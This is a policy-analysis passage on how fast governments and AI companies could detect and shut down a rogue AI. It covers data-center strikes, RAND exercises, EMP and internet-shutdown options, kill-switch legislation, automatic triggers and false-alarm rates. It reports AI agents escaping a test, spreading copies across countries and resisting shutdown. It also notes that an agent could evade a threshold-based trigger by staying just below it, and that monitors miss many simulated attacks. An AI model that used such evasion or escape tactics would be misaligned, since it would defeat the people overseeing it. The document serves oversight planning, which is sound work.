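The same war provides a rare documented case of weapons hitting data centers. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that around 60 cloud services went down in the region. AWS later said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had caused damage (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reports that part of the outage came from a power cut prompted by the fire risk, and that AWS needed permission to restore power.

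The outage began the same day, but recovery was slow. The Nation Thailand reports that about 36 hours after the first strike, two of the three groups of data centers in the Emirates were still badly impaired. At the end of April, AWS still couldn't support customers' applications in either country, and full recovery was expected to take nearly six months (Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026).

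Cloud companies keep several groups of data centers in each region so that one can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that many customers' backup plans failed because two groups in the Emirates went down at once. The third group there kept running. AWS had 123 such groups worldwide, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*, and advised customers to back up their data and consider moving their work elsewhere. An AI agent with a paid account could also back up its data and move its work.

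### Whether a strike could stop a rogue AI

A strike can permanently disable computers at a known address. It would be most useful if a dangerous system needed rare hardware in one large data center and the people running it refused to switch it off. Current frontier models partly fit this description because each copy needs dozens of expensive chips.

Commanders would first need to know where the system was running. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, but a data center running a rogue AI looks like any other. Even OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own computers, and an outside government would have started with less information.

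Officials would also need to know who was responsible. An attack that seems to come from a foreign company's servers might come from someone who has rented or hijacked them. If officials got this wrong, they could destroy an innocent company's property, kill its staff and leave the AI running.

The country where the data center stands would usually have to consent to a strike. If it did, its own police or engineers could instead enter the building and turn off the machines, which would be safer than bombing them and would preserve evidence. A strike without consent could start a war, possibly with a nuclear power, so diplomacy might take much longer than a missile's flight. Troops could seize a site and disconnect only the relevant computers, but they would usually need consent too, and would take at least most of a day to get there.

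Striking an AI system is much harder when its copies are spread across several countries. In the test by Air and colleagues, the chain of copies spread from one country to three others in under three hours, so a government trying to strike every machine would have had to attack or persuade four countries. At that pace, the chain would have made about 80 copies during one 72-hour planning cycle if every attempt succeeded. If a strike missed even one copy, the spread could start again. Weapons that affect a whole region, such as the electromagnetic pulses some researchers have proposed, would hit more machines but do far more harm to people.

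The armed forces' speed now depends partly on AI. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language functions, and that a Pentagon official described replacing it on classified networks as a lot of work. If the rogue system were related to a model the military used, commanders might have to turn off some of their tools and return to slower methods.

### Fastest time, usual time and longest step

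Automatic guns respond within seconds, but only to threats they were built for. The fastest recorded response in this section that involved a human order was in 2001, when the fighters took off 15 minutes after the call. The nuclear procedure is designed to launch missiles about three minutes after an order, though no president has used it in response to an attack.

The US military usually takes three days to prepare air strikes, and most of that time goes to planning. Paratroopers can leave in less than a day, but a large force needs several months to deploy. In the Gulf build-up, assembling and moving the troops took longest. On September 11, 2001, authorizing pilots to shoot took far longer than getting them into the air. There is no record of a military strike on a rogue AI, but finding the right building and getting consent to attack it would probably take longer than the attack.

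## Exercises and studies of a response to a rogue AI

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI system that was spreading around the world and resisting shutdown. The closest evidence comes from exercises in which officials rehearsed such a crisis and from studies of the possible responses. The exercises show fairly well where decisions are delayed, but they are a poor guide to how long decisions take.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

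*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the research organization RAND began in spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour meeting that required no preparation. Between 11 and 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the US president. After an expert briefed them, the participants discussed possible actions and recommended what the president should do. A facilitator played the national security advisor and led the discussion.

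The four runs had 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts, so the third group is weaker evidence of how a real committee would behave.

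The meeting had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later in game time, participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

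### What the participants chose and what they lacked

In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on who was to blame. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so a wrong guess would have been harmful and hard to reverse.

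Participants also suggested measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This may be the exercise's most useful result for response time, because officials could start on these measures before learning who had attacked.

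In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous, while others feared losing equipment needed to end the crisis.

Participants most lacked a quick way to find out who was behind an attack. They also didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them. Private companies own most of the relevant networks and employ most of the AI experts, so the government would have needed their help. Participants also wanted communications that the agents couldn't have compromised, backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel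 to China, and a plan written in advance. Few of these could be ready within a week of an attack.

### What a two-hour discussion can show about decision time

The scenario's designers chose the one-week gap between the attack and its attribution, and Smith and colleagues report no decision times. A week is at least plausible, since in July 2026 OpenAI took about nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's data to connect the attack with its own agents. The meeting ended after two hours however difficult the decision was, so its length doesn't show how quickly the participants could decide.

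The exercise is better evidence about the order of the steps. In every run, participants tried to work out who was responsible, and their choice of response depended on the answer. Until they knew, they hadn't fully recognized what was happening, so the week counts mostly as detection time. Even a government that could decide within an hour would have had to wait that week before taking any measure that depended on who the attacker was.

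A discussion exercise leaves out much of what makes real decisions slow. Nobody had to reach a minister at night, persuade the president or discover that an order had failed. In the second turn, participants learned for certain that AI agents were responsible, whereas real officials might get conflicting reports. The designers had fixed the second turn in advance, so the exercise couldn't test whether the first turn's measures would have worked. But a discussion can also make officials look slower than they are. A real government would have thousands of people investigating, and might learn within a day what participants learned only after a week in the scenario.

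### An electromagnetic pulse

In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI countermeasures as last resorts. He chose them because the United States might be able to use them worldwide, at short notice and on its own. He assumed that the rogue AI had spread across the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. The study did not cover local measures, such as cutting power to a data center.

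To create the pulse, the United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and antennas, which can destroy electronics. At the pulse's peak of 50,000 volts per meter, a one-centimeter antenna would pick up 500 volts, which can ruin small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off.

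A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. The number of explosions needed is therefore about

number of explosions = area to cover in square kilometers / 100,000.

Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150 explosions. The atmosphere would need time to recover between them, and Vermeer doesn't know how much, so the length of the whole operation is unknown.

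The pulses could wreck the power and communications that people would need to keep fighting, while the AI might recover from backups. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate. The United States would probably have to explain itself to them beforehand, so using this option would take longer than the few minutes needed to launch a missile.

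### A global internet shutdown

A government could try to make internet providers withdraw their routes, as Egypt did nationally in 2011. To do this globally, it would need to control nearly all the largest networks at the same time, and most of them are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

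Attacking DNS, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks more practical. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of the twelve are headquartered in the United States. But many other servers keep copies of the root information, so most lookups would probably take about a day to fail, which is too slow for many versions of the hours scenario. An AI system could also use numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

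Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and companies have built or planned more than 600 submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would keep working. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible to carry out quickly enough to be useful.

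Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, without the internet to coordinate the work. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the control systems of critical infrastructure.

### AI countermeasures

Vermeer considers two types of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to be very good at breaking into computers, and digital vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them.

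A hunter/killer AI would have a large advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power one machine at a time. But the hunter/killer AI might be difficult to control, and the restrictions needed to keep it safe might make it lose. An off switch in digital vermin would have a similar drawback, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

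Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. Someone would first have to build them, so they aren't yet available at short notice. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, to eliminate what is left of the AI, because they don't immediately cut off the infrastructure it depends on.

Nobody has used any of the three options against a rogue AI, so there are no recorded times for them. Vermeer suggests combining them, with the pulse as the last resort, but accepts that even this might fail. His conclusion that prevention and advance coordination matter more seems right for an AI that has already spread worldwide, but we can't infer much from it about the chances of stopping a system in its first hours, while it is still running at one known site.

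### Preparedness frameworks

In a July 2025 report, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among AI companies. The report's key findings include no time estimates, but they do include the possibility that an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, in which case containment may not work. Their proposals include shared detection criteria, escalation procedures that companies practise regularly, and quick, flexible containment measures.

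Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework sorts responses into three classes. It also distinguishes hostile AI systems, which will work against the response, from accidental losses of control, where the danger comes from systems interacting too fast or depending too closely on one another.

| Class | Scale of the response | Against a hostile AI | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Monitor and isolate the system | Automatic kill switches and limits on agents' actions |
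| 1 | Restrictions on data centers, networks or robots | Divide or shut down networks and deny the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shut down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

The classes measure severity and have no response times attached, although Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could move faster than humans can make decisions. The closest he comes to an estimate is about the harm the response could do, as he expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe supply shortages.

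Officials would move up to a stronger class of measure when the incident had done about as much damage as that measure would do. This is sensible for harm that grows steadily, but risky for harm that keeps doubling. If damage doubles every day, an incident that has done 1% of the threshold damage reaches the threshold in less than a week. Officials would have to act on a forecast, and each move up would also need approval from a higher level.

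Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare for the side effects of their own measures, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that people could survive it. Preparation could therefore shorten the time leaders take to decide, though it would not make the shutdown itself faster.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss emergency shutdown in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They would start by finding the hardware a rogue AI is running on, perhaps from its internet address, but say this could be effectively impossible. To slow its spread, they suggest identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and freelance job sites. They also want fail-safe mechanisms in systems such as stock markets and power grids, where one failure can set off others. For an AI that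 has spread to personal computers, they list partial power cuts, electromagnetic pulses and cyberweapons as subjects for research, but don't know whether any would work.

Barnett and colleagues rate how ready the technology is for measures that would help in an emergency, but they don't estimate or assume any response times. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers get the highest rating, which means no technical obstacle remains. Chips that verify their own location get the lowest rating. A measure can be rated highly even if no one has put it in place, and Barnett and colleagues urge governments to build these systems before they need them.

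### Other exercises in 2025 and 2026

Few published accounts of AI exercises give the time that decisions took. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) comes closest to describing the delay. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared and took away much of the players' leverage.

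The officials had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model, and international negotiations were too slow to help. The criminals were human, but a rogue AI would probably cause the same difficulties. Shamir and colleagues' summary of the findings doesn't quantify any of these delays.

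Other exercises dealt with different dangers. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on US infrastructure. In an Arctic wargame described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the designers set the pace, as in Robot Insurgency, with five turns representing about 24 hours of decisions.

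AI companies have also been preparing for the aftermath of a disaster, according to Curi (2026) in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing for a backlash from the public and Washington. These rehearsals could help the companies handle a political crisis, but they wouldn't show how quickly the companies could shut down a model.

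Exercises can be designed to measure response times, as the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting exercises were. An AI company could stage a realistic alarm and record when staff recognized the problem, when someone ordered a shutdown and when the last copy of the AI stopped. The staff shouldn't know it is a drill, because in real incidents much of the delay comes from people deciding whether an alarm is serious.

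## Standing authority and automatic shutdown

When an alarm sounds, people often lose time working out whether it is serious and who is allowed to act. They can avoid some of this delay by giving a named person standing authority to stop the process, or by setting an automatic trigger to halt it and investigating afterwards.

Standing authority shortens only the decision time. Somebody still has to notice the problem, and the shutdown itself takes as long as before. An automatic trigger removes the decision time and the part of detection time spent waiting for a person to read and understand a warning.

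In July 2026 OpenAI took about twelve days to respond to its agents, but at most five and a half hours of that time passed between the alert and the first order to stop. Standing authority could have saved only those hours, while a trigger that halted the tests when agents first reached the internet could have saved nearly all of the twelve days.

An automatic shutdown needs a signal that a machine can measure and that reliably indicates trouble. Power grids use frequency, which lets relays disconnect customers within about a second, and stock exchanges use prices.

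### How US exchanges halt trading

The pause that ended the fall in E-mini futures during the 2010 flash crash lasted five seconds and covered one exchange. The slower rules for halting the whole US share market compare the S&P 500 index with the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | When the rule applies | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
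| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Any time in the trading day | Rest of the day |

NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes what happens when the index crosses a threshold. Trading in shares and options stops, but traders can still cancel orders or send new ones for the reopening. At least 15 minutes later, an auction matches the waiting orders in each share at a single price, and normal trading resumes. On the New York Stock Exchange, a firm responsible for orderly trading in a share can run that share's auction by hand if conditions require it. The first two thresholds can each halt trading only once a day, so after a halt at 7%, the next can come only at 13%.

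According to CertFuel, an exam-preparation site, trading in an individual share pauses for five minutes if the price reaches the edge of the share's own permitted band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds.

### Whether the halts help

The market-wide rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Texas Public Radio (2020) reported that the last such halt before these was in October 1997. The exchanges later studied all four halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

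| Date | Index down 7% at | After trading resumed | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Rose at first | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Rose somewhat, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, fell again | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rose | −5.2% |

On 16 March the trigger came one second after the market opened, too soon for a person to have decided to halt trading and before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions.

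The halts were meant to slow the falls rather than stop them, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, but it consisted of the exchanges, with large trading firms as advisers. An academic paper, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, reports more mixed results. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but trading volume rose and people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that on balance the halts helped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission made the rule permanent in March 2022 (SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022)).

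The main worry about such rules is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it locks them in, and so cause it. WFE Research, which belongs to the exchanges' trade association, found that traders instead held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. That is some evidence against the effect, but there were only four halts, and three came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush. On those three days the E-mini had also hit its own overnight limit before the share market opened, so much of the selling pressure had built up outside the share market.

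An AI agent that knew the threshold for an automatic shutdown could stay just below it. If sending 100 gigabytes in an hour triggered a halt, the agent could send 99. Traders can't avoid a market-wide halt this way, because none of them can hide a 7% fall in the index. A trigger for agents therefore works best against accidents, and works against a hostile agent only if it measures something the agent can't avoid doing.

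### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI combined standing authority with a deadline. A monitoring system reads agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

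The new rule matters most when nobody is sure whether something is wrong. On 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if somebody had classed the alert as severe, the staff would have needed proof that nothing was wrong to let the run continue, and they plainly couldn't have had it.

Thirty minutes is quick for a human decision, but a fast connection can transfer a one-terabyte model in 13 minutes, and the average criminal intruder reaches a second computer in 29 minutes.

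OpenAI is also building a system to terminate tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond within "a short period of time", which it doesn't specify. In Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company describes its goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A separate tool would let staff halt all tests or all agents of a given type at once. That would shorten the time needed to carry out a shutdown, which was more than seven hours for OpenAI in July.

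OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood, and it didn't say how many false alarms the system produces. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the system can pick out real threats or would page staff about everything.

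Anthropic has published results from a test of its monitoring. Axios reports that the company ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks all ten times and never caught 20 of them.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid license. If the license had to be renewed every day, a runaway system would lose its chips within a day even if nobody had noticed it, provided it couldn't obtain or forge a renewal. Existing versions of this technology aren't secure against a determined attacker, and the scheme would work only if every country with access to advanced chips took part.

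### The AI Kill Switch Act

A company's own rules apply only to that company, and it can drop them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the US government standing authority over the largest AI systems.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four things would count:

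- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting the whole system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check that it had.

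The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill applies only if a company's revenue from its system is at least $500 million a year, and for a company at that threshold, that maximum is about 15 times the system's daily revenue.

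The bill would shorten decision time by settling who may act, but it would do little to speed up detection. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the Secretary had no other source, an order might come more than two weeks after the company knew of the danger. Such a delay would make the order useless in the hours scenario and late in much of the weeks scenario.

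### Why the bill might not have covered the July attack

The bill doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill also covers only systems offered to third parties. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

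The exclusion may be narrower than it looks. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents running commands on another company's servers are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers could argue about it for longer than an hours scenario lasts. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters probably weren't thinking of agents escaping a test. Congress could close the gap by ending the exclusion once a system reaches computers outside the test.

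The revenue rule has a similar problem. It is based on what the company earned from the technology in the previous calendar year, when a new model would have earned nothing. Officials would have to treat successive models as one technology, or use their power under the bill to change the definition by regulation.

### Its prospects and the arguments about it

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. If it does lapse, he would have more influence over a second attempt, because House Democrats will control the chamber and have elected him to a leadership post.

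Passing a bill looks harder in the Senate. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill that month, but Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote. Senator Mark Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

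In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, argues that no current law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their own systems, and Lieu says that the government needs "clear authority and process". The June 2026 order to Anthropic supports Lieu's point, because officials had to use an export rule of doubtful relevance. The bill might not have helped them, though, because getting around a model's safeguards, as people had done in June, isn't obviously one of the four incidents it covers.

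In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier argue that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who can act. It lists the measures the Secretary can order but leaves the Secretary to decide what is "proportionate", and an order to one company can't stop copies on machines that the company doesn't control. The objection is strongest on when the Secretary can act, because the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum level of harm. An agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a job sooner might qualify. A Secretary could use such a broad power against a company for political reasons. A narrower definition would reduce that risk, but officials would then need more time to show that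 an incident met it.

### False warnings in 1979, 1983 and 2018

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario was running on the live warning system. Staff checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert after about six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him aboard.

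On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he wasn't certain. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had picked up nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

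On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The system let one person send such a warning alone. The agency knew within minutes that the warning was false but took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no correction prepared.

In 1979 the military took reversible steps, such as launching fighters, while staff were still checking the warning. Launching missiles required a separate decision. If either country had connected its warning system directly to its missiles, a training scenario or sunlight on clouds might have started a nuclear war. Hawaii's officials had set up a way to send a warning very quickly but had forgotten to do the same for a correction.

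### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of dangerous agent runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If b is the share of runs that are dangerous, then

share of alarms that are real = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.001(1 − b)).

| Dangerous runs | Real alarms per million runs | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
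|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

In the first row, staff would check about 1,100 alarms for each real one. At half an hour per alarm, a company with a million runs a day would need more than 60 people checking alarms full time. They would probably start to skim the alarms. On the morning of its trading loss, Knight Capital's staff received 97 warnings in a type of message they didn't usually read.

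A second check helps a lot if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it also catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly confirms only 1% of the false alarms, the share of alarms that are real in the first row rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%. Ground radar provided the second check on the Soviet satellites in 1983, and satellites and radars provided it for the screens at NORAD in 1979. For an AI agent, the second check could be a record of network traffic that the agent can't edit. But if both checks must agree, they catch only 81% of the dangerous runs, and the second check takes time.

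The last row is closer to a test like OpenAI's, in which capable agents without their usual safeguards attempted impossible tasks. An automatic halt would seldom be wrong in such a test.

### Reversible pauses and irreversible acts

Responding to an alarm that is probably false can still be worthwhile if an unnecessary response does little harm. If C is the harm done by responding to a false alarm and H is the harm prevented by responding to a real one, a response is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds C / (C + H). The values of C and H are hypothetical.

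| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is real | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one test | $1,000 | $10 million | 0.01% |
| Withdraw a public model for a week | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Black out a region | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% |

A 0.09% chance that an alarm is real is enough to justify pausing the test, but not nearly enough to justify the other two. The pause also gives staff time to investigate, which may raise the chance to 50% or reduce it to nothing. So automatic triggers suit minor, reversible steps such as pausing a test or cutting one machine's connection. People should decide on drastic steps, and they should have standing authority so that they don't lose hours finding out who may act.

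Some pauses are irreversible. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Companies can reduce this risk by giving agents safe stopping points.

Someone also has to be able to end the pause. The US government took 18 days to lift its June order against Anthropic. If a false alarm could lead to an 18-day pause, a company's managers would have good reason to set the trigger too high or disable it.
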